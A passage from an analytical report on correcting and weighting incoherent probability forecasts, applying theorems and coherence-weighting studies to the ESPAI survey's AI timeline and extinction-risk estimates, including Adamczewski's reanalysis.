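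| Subject | People | As stated | Each person corrected | Plain average of the panel | Panel combined and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

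Correcting each person's answers reduced the error by 9% to 19%. The theorem already implied that the error would fall, so only the size of the reduction is informative. A better test, which the theorem doesn't cover, is how much higher the average probability was for events that happened than for events that didn't. Individual correction widened this gap in all five sets, including from 6 to 11 percentage points for stocks.

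For whole panels, plain averaging produced more than two thirds of the total improvement in every set except stocks, and making the probabilities coherent added the rest. Coherence would probably help less in an AI survey, because these forecasters judged many overlapping combinations and so had far more chances to contradict themselves than someone giving three answers about one milestone.

### The distance measure sets the averaging rule

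Squared distance is only one way to measure how far apart two probabilities are. Hess and Levine compare it with alternatives such as the binary Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a corrected probability p and a stated probability q is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q is the extra penalty a forecaster should expect under a logarithmic scoring rule for saying q when the true chance is p. A forecaster's penalty under this rule is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so it is severe for confident mistakes.

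When several people judge the same event, coherence requires a single probability for all of them, and the distance measure determines which one. Squared distance gives the ordinary average of their probabilities. The binary Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the probability whose odds are the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. In an example from Hess and Levine, three people say 10%, 30% and 50%. The average is 30%. Their odds are 1/9, 3/7 and 1, and the geometric mean of these is about 0.36, which is a probability of 27%.

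Coherentizing two groups' answers to equivalent questions amounts to choosing a rule for averaging them. With squared distance and equal weights, the result is the same average of the two answer formats' curves that AI Impacts already calculates for HLMI. Coherentizing the answers adds no information about which format to trust.

For moderate probabilities, the choice of rule makes little difference. The ordinary average of 50% and 30% is 40%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 39.6%. But members of the public estimated extinction risk at 5% in one response format and 1 in 15 million in another. For those answers, the ordinary average is 2.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 17,000. These results differ by a factor of more than 400, although both count as "the nearest coherent answer".

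The geometric rule also fails when people answer 0%. A single 0% makes the geometric mean zero, however many others disagree, and if someone else answers 100%, the mean is undefined. At least half of the fixed-years group gave FAOL a 0% chance within ten years, so anyone pooling individual answers this way would first have to replace those zeros with a small number, and the result would depend heavily on the number they picked.

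#### Reasons to prefer one measure

One reason is the penalty that an analyst wants to minimize. For each scoring rule, the theorem provides a correction that lowers the penalty in every outcome, but that correction may not do so under other rules. The Kullback-Leibler correction moves Hugo's first two answers to 24.7% instead of 25%. If the milestone arrives within ten years, this correction raises his total squared error from 1.290 to 1.295. Under the logarithmic rule, the same correction lowers his penalty in every outcome.

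Another approach is to ask how the answers came about. Minimizing squared distance gives the most likely underlying probabilities if each answer is a coherent probability plus an independent random error, and the errors are equally large on average. Hess and Levine give a similar justification for the Kullback-Leibler divergence with p and q swapped. If each expert has watched a number of independent trials and reports how often the event occurred, minimizing the swapped divergence gives the most likely true probabilities, provided that experts who saw more trials get more weight. With equal weights it also yields the ordinary average, so choosing the Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't by itself determine the averaging rule.

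The assumptions that errors are independent and equal in size don't fit a framing gap well. People who read the same form don't make independent errors, because its wording pushes many of them in the same direction. Errors of equal size are also implausible for rare events, since a five-point error is much larger relative to a probability of 0.1% than to one of 50%.

#### How many answers count

The number of answers for each date also affects the result. If 300 people give a milestone a 30% chance by 2040 and 100 others give it a 20% chance by 2050, weighting every person equally produces 27.5% for both dates, while weighting the two groups equally produces 25%.

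The number of questions has a similar effect. If respondents give HLMI a 60% chance by some date and a single task only 40%, both answers become 50%. If they give three tasks 40% each, all four answers become 45%, because the 60% is now averaged with three answers of 40%. Adding tasks to the questionnaire would therefore lower the corrected forecast for HLMI even if the new answers only repeated the old ones.

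Hess and Levine discuss a related problem, in which experts can gain influence by stating the same belief in several ways. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of clouds has already implied a 30% chance of sun, and shouldn't gain influence by saying so. Hess and Levine propose measuring disagreement with all of an expert's answers and everything they imply, so that restating a belief makes no difference. This works for experts whose answers are already coherent, but many survey respondents' answers are not.

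### Correct first or combine first

If several people give incoherent answers, an analyst can correct each person's answers and then average them, or average first and then correct the average. The analyst can also do both in one step by finding the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total distance from everyone's answers. Pettigrew asks when these procedures give the same result.

In his example, two flu experts judge whether the next pandemic will occur in 2019. Amira gives 50% for yes and 10% for no, while Benito gives 20% and 60%. Amira's opinion has a weight of 40% and Benito's 60%. Replacing each expert's answers with the nearest pair that adds up to 100%, measured by squared distance, gives 70% and 30% for Amira and 30% and 70% for Benito. The weighted average for yes is then 46%. Averaging first gives 32% for yes and 40% for no. These add up to 28 points less than 100%,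 so each is raised by 14 points, and yes again comes to 46%.

The order of correcting and averaging matters if the analyst keeps the ordinary average but corrects with a generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence, which multiplies both answers by the same factor instead of adding the same amount. Correcting first gives 48% for yes, while averaging first gives 44%. Pettigrew proves that, in a large family of distance measures, only squared distance gives the same result in either order when combined with ordinary averaging. The generalized divergence does so when combined with geometric averaging.

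Pettigrew thinks that an analyst should want the procedures to agree. If they don't, and there is no principled reason to prefer one, nobody can justify acting on one result rather than another. The cause of the incoherence might provide a reason. If people contradicted themselves because they considered each question separately, perhaps the analyst should also keep the questions separate for as long as possible, by averaging first. He finds this argument weak, because considering the questions separately produced the mistake.

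His proofs about order cover events of which exactly one must happen, such as yes and no. Forecasts for successive deadlines are different, and here the order can matter even with squared distance. Suppose Hugo gives 30% by 2040 and 20% by 2050, while another invented respondent, Ines, gives 10% and 40%:

| | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct Hugo to 25% and 25%, then average | 17.5% | 32.5% |
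| Average, then correct if necessary | 20% | 30% |

Ines's steep rise outweighs Hugo's fall, so the plain average is already coherent and the second procedure leaves it unchanged. When answers must add up to 100%, everyone's shortfall affects the correction, but a rule about deadlines doesn't change the answers of people who already obey it. Because both results are coherent, neither is better in every outcome. Correcting first does better if the milestone arrives between 2040 and 2050, and averaging first does better otherwise. The one-step method gives the same result as averaging first, because the coherent point with the smallest total squared distance from everyone's answers is always the one nearest to their average.

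Correcting each person's answers before averaging them can change a lot of answers. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students about the weather, and none of the students was fully coherent. In AI surveys, the choice between correcting before or after averaging arises only for contradictions within one person's answers. When random groups answer different questions, there is nothing to correct until someone has averaged each group's answers. In *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, Pettigrew (2022) considers how to pool the judgments of people who judged different things, and argues that four existing proposals fail.

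A panel whose members answer different questions can produce an incoherent average even when every member is coherent. Predd and colleagues imagine three judges who each skip one of three questions, about an event p, an event q, and both together. Alice gives 75% for p and 20% for q, Bob gives 60% for p and 40% for both together, and Chris gives 0% for q and 0% for both together. The average for both together is 20%, but the average for q is only 10%, which is incoherent because both events together can't be more likely than q alone. Random assignment largely rules out this explanation for the gaps in ESPAI, but the problem remains a concern for small panels and for surveys that let people choose their questions.

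### Coherent and wrong

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. According to Collins and colleagues, one school of decision science has long judged people by whether their answers are consistent with each other, and another by whether they match the facts. They report that early studies found no reliable connection between the two, but they think those studies were too small to detect one. They also describe "incidental coherence", in which people avoid contradictions without knowing anything. Answering 50% to both a question and its opposite is coherent, and so is being certain of something false.

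Making the stock forecasts coherent did not make them accurate. After individual correction, their average squared error was still 0.273, worse than the 0.250 that anyone would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

The theorem compares an incoherent set of answers only with a corrected version of the same set. It doesn't show that coherent people know more than incoherent people, and a careless but well-informed forecaster can easily beat a consistent one who knows nothing. Hugo can be sure, without learning anything about AI, that some other set of answers will have a lower total error than his. Philosophers use this result to argue that rational beliefs must be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* credits the original version of the argument to James Joyce in 1998. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions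 for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to scoring rules that don't add up separate penalties for each question.

A more serious problem for surveys is that respondents may not believe the numbers they give. Pettigrew explicitly sets this case aside and assumes that people really hold the incoherent opinions. Suppose a respondent thinks the chance of a milestone arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years is 30%, 50% and 60%, but misreads the form and enters the chance for each separate period, giving 30%, 20% and 10%. The nearest coherent set is 20% for all three dates. Overall this is slightly closer to what they meant, but it is still 30 points too low at 20 years and 40 points too low at 40 years, and it changes the 10-year answer, which was right. If the milestone arrives within ten years, this correction lowers the total penalty from 1.94 to 1.92, as the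 theorem implies, while undoing the misreading would have lowered it to 0.90.

Even without a misreading, the theorem doesn't determine which coherent answers to adopt. Hugo could have settled on 30%, 30% and 60%, or on 20%, 20% and 60%. Neither set is guaranteed to beat his original answers, but the higher set does better than the nearest coherent set if the milestone arrives within ten years, and the lower set does better if it takes more than twenty. To choose between them, he would need evidence about when the milestone is likely to arrive.

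## Giving more weight to coherent respondents

Correcting Hugo's answers removes his contradiction but leaves him with as much influence on the average as anyone else. Coherence weighting gives more weight to respondents with lower incoherence scores, on the theory that people who contradict themselves are also more often wrong. It has improved accuracy in most experiments, by up to 38%. AI surveys provide much less basis for setting different weights, because about 93% of the 2023 respondents would share the best score on the simplest test.

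### From a score to a weight

Collins and colleagues compare three formulas for turning an incoherence score, ι, into a weight, w. Each contains a tuning parameter, β, which the analyst chooses.

- Exponential: w = e^(−βι)
- Standardized linear: w = ((m − ι)/m)^β, where m is the highest score in the panel
- Rank: w = (1/r)^β, where r is the person's rank, counting from the most coherent, and people who tie share the average of their ranks

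The analyst multiplies each person's answer by their weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. When β is 0, everyone counts equally. As β rises, the most coherent people count for more.

Hugo's score was 0.071, which gives him an exponential weight of 0.93, 0.49 or 0.001, depending on whether β is 1, 10 or 100. The other two formulas also depend on who else is in the panel. Suppose he joins two perfectly coherent people and an invented fourth member, Jack, whose score is 0.3. Hugo's weight, as a fraction of a coherent member's, is then:

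| Formula | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.001 |
| Standardized linear | 0.76 | 0.07 | almost 0 |
| Rank | 0.50 | 0.001 | almost 0 |

The choice of β can matter more than the choice of formula. If Ana gives a milestone a 50% chance within 20 years and Hugo's corrected answer is 25%, their plain average is 37.5%. With exponential weights, the average is 38% when β is 1, 42% when β is 10 and almost 50% when β is 100.

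The linear and rank formulas also give odd results. The linear formula always gives the least coherent person a weight of zero, so on a panel of two, only one person's answers count. It also makes Hugo's weight depend on other people's mistakes. If someone with a score of 1 joined the panel, Hugo's weight at β = 1 would rise from 0.76 to 0.93. At β = 1, the rank formula gives the second most coherent person half the weight of the most coherent, even if their scores are nearly identical. Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential formula, mainly because it lets an analyst apply a mild penalty.

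### Gains from adjusting and gains from weighting

Researchers often adjust people's answers and weight the people in the same step, which makes it hard to tell how much the weights contributed. Collins and colleagues credit *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) with showing that coherence weighting improves group forecasts about sports and the economy. But the 2008 method also adjusts the answers, which reduces error even without weighting.

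*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) describes the largest test. It used nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people, or roughly 30 estimates each. To isolate the effect of the weights, the researchers adjusted the estimates once with equal weights and once with weights based on each person's credibility. Incoherence was one of two measures of credibility. The credibility-weighted versions were significantly more accurate.

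In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) studied far fewer people but designed the questions to reveal incoherence. They gave 58 psychology students four linked statements on each of 60 topics. For example, the students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Adjusting the answers to make them coherent and giving more weight to the more coherent students improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average.

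Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the same students' answers to find out how much of this came from weighting. They first adjusted everyone's answers, then compared weighted averages with equal-weighted ones in thousands of simulated panels. In the best case, weighting reduced the average absolute error by a further 21.4%.

That figure is probably optimistic, because it is the best result from many combinations of formula, β and panel size. It also comes from simulated panels of 100 drawn from groups of about 30 students, so each panel contains nearly everyone in the group, most of them several times. With β at 100, only the few students who were most coherent on each question affect the result.

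The apparent benefit of weighting also depends on how error is measured. People can lower their expected absolute error by exaggerating their confidence, and Collins and colleagues found that strong weights often selected people who were both coherent and certain. Suppose a panel's average gives the true statement 70% on every question, while one member is always certain and is right four times out of five. The panel's absolute error is 0.30 and the member's is 0.20, so listening only to the member looks like an improvement. Under squared error, the panel scores 0.09 and the member still scores 0.20, so listening only to the member looks like a mistake. Karvetski and colleagues used squared error, which suggests that the whole procedure has a real benefit, but their 30% figure includes the effect of the adjustment.

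*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary probability judgments with relative judgments that the researchers converted into probabilities. Adjusting the judgments improved accuracy every time. Giving more weight to coherent respondents could also help, but the benefit depended on how the questions were asked and on the weighting formula. The benefit was also larger for the questions used to score coherence than for unrelated ones.

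Weighting respondents by coherence can also fail to improve accuracy once their probabilities have been adjusted to add up correctly. Fifty British intelligence analysts used statistics about four tribes to estimate the probability that a man belonged to each one. Their four probabilities added up to far more than 100%. Adjusting them to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, but then weighting the analysts by coherence did slightly worse than weighting them equally.

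### Why coherent people might be right

Collins and colleagues propose two reasons why weighting by coherence works. In some tasks, people need the laws of probability to get the right answer, so being coherent makes them accurate. In others, people who know the answer happen to be coherent, and coherence is only a sign of their knowledge.

The first reason applies to the Turtle Island experiments, in which 2,858 people judged the chances that turtles belonged to one of two species that look identical but differ genetically. Suppose 20% of the turtles belong to the first species, and a certain form of a gene occurs in 70% of that species and 20% of the other. The share of all turtles with this form must be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20%, or 30%. A turtle with this form has a 14/30, or 47%, chance of belonging to the first species. Anyone whose answers fit the given numbers is correct, whether or not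 they know anything about turtles. Weighting produced its largest gain in these experiments, a 38.0% reduction in absolute error, again in the best case.

The moon-landing question illustrates the second reason. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give him 100%, Aldrin 0% and "one of the two" 100%. These answers are coherent even if the person has never thought about how probabilities add up. Someone who is guessing has to make an effort to be as consistent.

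Some of the students saw all the statements about a topic in a row, while others rated one statement on every topic before returning to the first. Weighting by coherence worked better for the second group, although staying consistent was much harder. In simulated panels of two, coherence weighting beat equal weighting at least 82% of the time when the statements were far apart, but in some cases only about 59% of the time when they were together. This is because anyone who can add can make the answers match when related questions appear together, while the people who stay consistent when the questions are far apart are mostly those who know the answer.

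The two reasons also predict how well a coherence score carries over to other questions. Students' coherence on 59 topics predicted their accuracy on the sixtieth poorly, presumably because knowing about the moon landings doesn't help with other subjects. Coherence carried over better on Turtle Island, where every question required the same kind of reasoning.

### When weighting makes forecasts worse

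A person can give coherent answers without knowing anything about the questions. Four Turtle Island participants answered 50% to every question, so their answers contained no contradictions but were off by about 25 percentage points on average. With β at 100, panels of 100 did slightly worse than panels of 25 in one version of the task, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone who answers this way. If one person in a group of 360 does so, a random panel of 25 includes that person about 7% of the time and a panel of 100 about 24% of the time.

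A well-chosen set of questions can detect this. Someone who gives 50% to a statement and 50% to its opposite passes a coherence test, so Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they ignored that pair and checked whether the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin added up to the probability for "one of the two". Answering 50% to all three fails, because the first two add up to 100%. The nearest coherent answers are 33%, 33% and 67%, so the incoherence score is 0.29. When β is 10, the exponential weight is only 0.06.

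People who are confidently wrong are harder to catch, because no formula can distinguish someone who is certain that Aldrin was the first person on the moon from someone who is certain that Armstrong was. Stronger weights are therefore riskier. In the students' data, raising β increased the average gain but reduced the share of panels that improved.

### Coherence tests and forecasting skill

Recent work instead measures coherence by testing people on probability before they make forecasts. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a questionnaire called the Coherence Forecasting Scale. In three forecasting tournaments with rewards for accuracy, people who scored higher on the scale made more accurate forecasts. Their scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait or demographic measure the researchers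 collected.

One part of the scale tests the rule that falling answers in ESPAI break, which is that an event can't be less likely by a later deadline than by an earlier one. *Developing and validating a method of coherence-based judgment aggregation* (Ho and Budescu, 2020), an earlier account of the project, lists separate scores for probabilities over different time horizons, over distances and for intervals, as well as for sets of two or three alternatives. When people retook the test a week later, the correlation between their old and new scores was 0.66 to 0.76. Coherence of this kind therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait, not just a result of how carefully someone filled in one form.

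Broader tests also predict accuracy. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a newsletter article about the work Mark Himmelstein led on the test, gives a figure of more than 60%. Both figures are for the whole test, so they don't show how much coherence contributes.

FutureSearch, which studies AI forecasting systems, reports a similar pattern among nine AI agents. It measured how far it had to move each agent's probabilities to make them consistent. The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed a shift of 0.96 points per question and was the most accurate, while the least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04 points and was the least accurate. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

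A more capable model may be both more coherent and more accurate, and the same could be true of people. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. If coherence mainly reflects general ability, it could still help identify good forecasters of elections and wars. But most respondents to AI surveys are already highly numerate, so a test of general ability may not distinguish those who understand where AI is heading.

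### The answers ESPAI removed

ESPAI already uses a crude form of coherence weighting. In 2023, 196 people by the preprint's count (206 by a later count) gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time. Grace and colleagues treated these sets as errors and removed them, in effect giving them a weight of 0 and all other sets a weight of 1. Collins and colleagues suggest testing a similar all-or-nothing rule that averages only the answers of people whose coherence meets some standard.

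The rule in ESPAI mostly excludes individual answers rather than whole respondents. Someone who gives falling probabilities for one task and rising ones for three others loses only the first set. The exception is the seven people who also lost fixed-years answers that added up to 100%. The team used their incoherence on one question as evidence about another.

Whether it is better to remove an incoherent set of answers or adjust it depends on what caused the incoherence. If Hugo made a slip, removing his answers discards a usable 60% for the last horizon. If he misread the form, adjusting his numbers would not recover his real forecast. Some respondents seem to have misread the form, so removal was a reasonable choice.

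### Can the method work for AI surveys?

Replacing this rule with one of the three formulas would change very little. Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,582 gave no falling probabilities, so they would all score zero on this test and get equal weights from any formula. People who put three numbers in the wrong order usually rushed or misunderstood, but getting the order right shows only that a person understood the form. The three numbers also appear one above the other, as in the version of the students' experiment where weighting worked less well, and the election data had far more estimates per person, roughly 30.

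#### Harder tests in the existing data

The survey contains harder tests, because respondents also answered related questions several pages apart. Everyone who forecast HLMI was also asked about four narrower tasks in the same format. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and wiring a new house 20%. The nearest coherent answers are 25% for both, which gives a score of 0.071, the same as Hugo's. Researchers could also compare each person's answers about extinction and "extremely bad" outcomes.

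However, these tests are easier to pass for people who expect little from AI. Someone who gives HLMI no chance within 20 years can give any task any probability over that period without contradicting themselves, while someone who gives HLMI a 60% chance has to give every task at least 60%. Giving more weight to people who pass would therefore tend to favor later dates, even if both kinds of respondent were equally well informed.

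The bias is similar for risk. A respondent who answers 0% for extinction always passes. Suppose one person gives 0.1% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 0.5% for extinction, while another gives 20% and 30%. Both are incoherent if we ignore extinction without HLMI, and the first person's figures differ by a factor of five. But the score measures differences in percentage points, so with β at 10 the first person gets an exponential weight of 0.97 and the second gets 0.49.

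#### Knowledge that nobody has

Coherence was a sign of knowledge in the students' experiment because some of them knew the answers, but nobody knows when HLMI will arrive. Respondents also can't calculate the date from numbers in the question, as was possible with the turtles. The people most likely to be coherent without trying are those who are certain, such as someone who answers 0% for every horizon, and certainty about 2047 is little evidence of expertise.

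There is still a case for weighting. Collins and colleagues expect forecasting to draw on both knowledge of the subject and the ability to combine probabilities, and the HLMI question requires some of that ability. A respondent who realizes that "every task" includes the hardest one will avoid a mistake that many others seem to make. In the tournaments, coherent people also tended to forecast real events better. Those forecasts could be scored, but no one can yet say whether the more coherent AI researchers are closer to the right date for HLMI.

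AI Impacts also has no direct way to choose β for long-range forecasts, because their outcomes aren't yet known. A mild setting would do little good or harm, while a strong one would give most of the weight to respondents chosen by an untested criterion.

Even perfect weights might not remove the largest contradictions. Each respondent sees only one answer format, so one group of fully coherent people could give 2040 in one format while the answers of another, equally coherent group implied 2057 in the other. Weighting would close that gap only if the less coherent people in each group caused it. The same applies to the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, which also come from different people.

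#### A better test for the next survey

AI Impacts could get a more useful coherence score by adding a few questions. Olson and Karvetski (2013), in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, used only two additional judgments for each question of interest. In ESPAI's fixed-years format, one page could ask for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, a later page for the chance that it arrives between 20 and 40 years from now, and a third for the chance within 40 years. The first two answers should add up to the third. The questions would be far enough apart that few people would make their answers match by adding them up, and anyone who answered 50% throughout would fail.

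Researchers could then compare coherent and incoherent respondents on tasks that machines have since mastered, and use the results to choose β. A value that works for tasks like songwriting and laundry may not suit a forecast for 2047, but it would be based on at least some evidence.

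## What the headline forecasts become after correction

Making the survey's answers coherent changes some headline figures a lot and others hardly at all. Reconciling the two answer formats leaves the best-known date, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, unchanged, but giving the forecasts for occupations equal weight moves it to the 2070s. The mean risk of extinction rises to about 17% or falls to about 13%, depending on which contradictions are removed. Only Adamczewski's corrected dates come from the individual answers. The other corrected figures below are approximate because they are calculated from published means, medians and dates.

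### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski returned to the individual 2023 answers and made four changes to how AI Impacts had analyzed and presented them, rating each change by its effect and by confidence that it is an improvement.

| Change | Effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use curves that pass through all three of a respondent's answers | minimal | high |
| Take the median of the curves instead of the mean | high | very low |
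| Pool tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) equally | high | moderate |
| Show the range of responses | high | very high |

The new combined curve gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski has the least confidence in the two changes that move these dates.

#### Curves that fit every answer

When a gamma curve fits a respondent's three points poorly, least squares tends to match two of them closely and miss the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. This raises the odds from 9:1 to about 5,000:1, but squared error treats it as a miss of ten percentage points.

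Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers and tried several remedies, including "flexible" curves that match every point exactly and a penalty based on logarithms. The combined curve hardly changed. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why, though averaging must explain much of it. If 15% of the curves were ten points too high in the same year and the rest were accurate, the mean of all the curves would be only 1.5 points too high.

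#### Medians instead of means

The choice between mean and median matters more because the individual curves differ so much. Suppose five respondents' curves for some year are at 0%, 2%, 10%, 95% and 100%. The mean is 41% and the median is 10%. If the middle respondent's curve rises to 80% over the next twenty years and the others don't change, the mean rises to 55% and the median to 80%.

The real curves behave in much the same way. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median starts below the mean and later rises above it, so the median gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. The effect is strongest for FAOL, where respondents' probabilities for 2080 cluster near 0% and near 100%. The mean can't reach 80% while a large minority stays near zero, which is why the old method doesn't reach an 80% chance of FAOL until 2843.

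Adamczewski had few other options. Answers of "never" make an average of years unusable, and curves near 0% or 100% distort the geometric mean of odds unless the analyst caps them. Capping all probabilities at about 10% and 90% gives roughly the same result as the ordinary mean, but Adamczewski considers that cap drastic for a survey that asked for the dates when the probability would reach 10% and 90%.

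Adamczewski chose the median over the mean on modest grounds. The median gives the same curve whether the analyst takes it over probabilities in a given year or over years at a given probability. It also has a precedent in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an earlier expert survey that fitted gamma curves and combined them by taking the median. Adamczewski still calls the mean "a reasonable option".

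#### One date for tasks and occupations

Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) before combining them. Since 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, Adamczewski resamples the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight. Each FAOL answer therefore counts about 2.2 times as much as each HLMI answer.

The published dates can be used to roughly separate the effect of pooling from the effect of using the median. With the old method, the pooled curve is the average of the HLMI and FAOL curves. Linear interpolation between the known points gives about 66% for HLMI and 35% for FAOL in 2080, so the pooled curve reaches about 50% that year. The real curves probably rise faster at first, so the pooled curve should reach 50% some years earlier.

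| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Pooled, mean (interpolated) | about 2037 | the 2070s | between 2110 and 2843 |
| Pooled, median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The second row has 2110 where Grace and colleagues published 2116, a small difference that Adamczewski doesn't explain.

Pooling therefore accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski says the new method gives very similar 50% dates to the old one when the two questions stay separate. The median mainly affects the ends of the curve, where it delays the 20% date by about eleven years and brings the 80% date forward by seven years to several centuries.

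The 2080 date also depends on the equal weights. Weighting by number of respondents instead would give HLMI 69% of the weight and move the interpolated 50% date to about 2068. The laws of probability don't require either choice of weights.

#### The objection to pooling

One objection to pooling the answers is that the two questions may describe different events. Only the HLMI question assumes undisrupted science, and some respondents may have answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption. If the events do differ, the pooled date is not a forecast of either one.

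Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already pools the two answer formats, and that anyone who opposes pooling on principle should separate the formats too. Adamczewski considers combining things that are partly alike and partly different a normal part of science. The comparison is a little unfair, because the two formats ask about the same event, while HLMI and FAOL are defined differently. Separate groups answered about HLMI and FAOL, and their dates may differ partly because the definitions do.

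Another argument for averaging is that it makes the forecasts coherent, and this argument works even if the two questions mean different things. HLMI implies FAOL, so FAOL should be at least as likely by any given year, but the combined answers make it less likely. The closest coherent forecast, using squared distance and equal weights, gives both questions the average of their curves, which is the pooled mean in the table. The argument fails if respondents misread one of the questions. Averaging also produces a forecast that probably nobody holds, in which machines master the last task and the last occupation in the same year.

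#### How much the experts disagree

Adamczewski is most confident about showing the range of responses. Earlier charts showed a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. That interval measures sampling error, and it is narrow because the sample is large. An interval containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of the curves, which runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Some of this spread comes from question wording, since half the respondents answered about tasks and half about occupations.

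Vasco Grilo shared the reanalysis in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025). A commenter, Dillon Grannis, objected to the upper end of the results, saying that a quarter of the experts were certain of automation by 2103 and so didn't seem like experts. Grilo agreed that those experts were overconfident.

Most people in that quarter never said they were certain. The survey didn't ask about 2103, and the fixed-probabilities group could not answer 100%. In the fixed-years group, at most 15% of people put HLMI above 95% at the last horizon, and at most 15% put FAOL above 60%. Since this group is half the pool, no more than about 8% of the pool can have written 100% for either milestone. The rest are in that quarter because their curves kept rising after their last answer. For example, the invented respondent Ana gives HLMI a 90% chance within 50 years, and her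 gamma curve rises to 98% by year 80.

Grilo's title is a fair description of 2073 compared with 2047, but the later date comes from counting a question that most reports leave out. Adamczewski advises against quoting 2073 alone and prefers to say that automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. However, 2048 and 2103 both depend on using the median, the change in which Adamczewski has very low confidence.

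The corrected dates have not replaced the original ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gives 2047 and mentions the 69-year gap separately. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for future editions, so the 2024 results may include a pooled date.

### Reconciling the two answer formats

The published wait of 24 years for HLMI is already a compromise between the two formats' 17 and 34 years. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally. Coherentizing with equal weights therefore leaves the date at 2047.

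Other ways of averaging the two answers give almost the same result. The arithmetic mean of 17 and 34 years is 25.5 years, which gives a date of 2048 or 2049. The median answers for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 50% and 30%, average to 40% under either averaging rule.

The date moves further if the analyst has a reason to prefer one format. For example, an analyst might trust the fixed-years format twice as much, perhaps because judging probabilities worked slightly better in experiments on other subjects. The combined curve reaches 50% after 24 years. The fixed-years group's mean answers imply about 39% at that point, so the other group must be near 61%. Weighting them two to one gives about 46%, which rises by roughly one percentage point a year and reaches 50% in 2050 or 2051. Using only the fixed-years format gives 2057, and using only the other format gives 2040.

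The forecasts for single tasks add little. Respondents expected AI to solve long-standing mathematical problems three years after HLMI. Giving those two forecast curves equal weight would move both dates to 2048 or 2049. Weighting every answer equally would leave HLMI at 2047, because the HLMI question has about seven times as many answers.

### Extinction estimates can move up or down

Extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, but the mean estimates were 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI in general. The nearest coherent answer is the same probability for both, which is 17.3% if each respondent is weighted equally and 17.8% if each wording is. The mean for the 100-year wording, 14.4%, is already below both figures, so it doesn't change.

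The combined median for the two wordings is probably still 5%. About 48% of the combined group answered 10% or more, so the median is below 10%, and few people choose a number between 5% and 10%. Pooling the individual answers is more useful here than averaging the two medians, 5% and 10%, which would give 7.5%.

The question about long-run outcomes lowers the estimate instead. Its mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%. If extinction always counts as extremely bad, and if AI could cause it only after HLMI arrives, the general extinction figure can't be higher than the figure for extremely bad outcomes. The nearest coherent answer to both questions is 12.6%. Applying all the rules at once gives 12.7% for every question if each answer counts equally. If each question counts equally, it gives 14.9%, except for the 100-year wording, which stays at 14.4%.

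Enforcing one rule raises the general estimate by one point, and adding a second rule lowers it by one to four points. An analyst who wanted a higher or lower figure could get it by choosing which contradictions to repair. The second rule is also debatable, because a less capable AI might contribute to extinction before HLMI exists.

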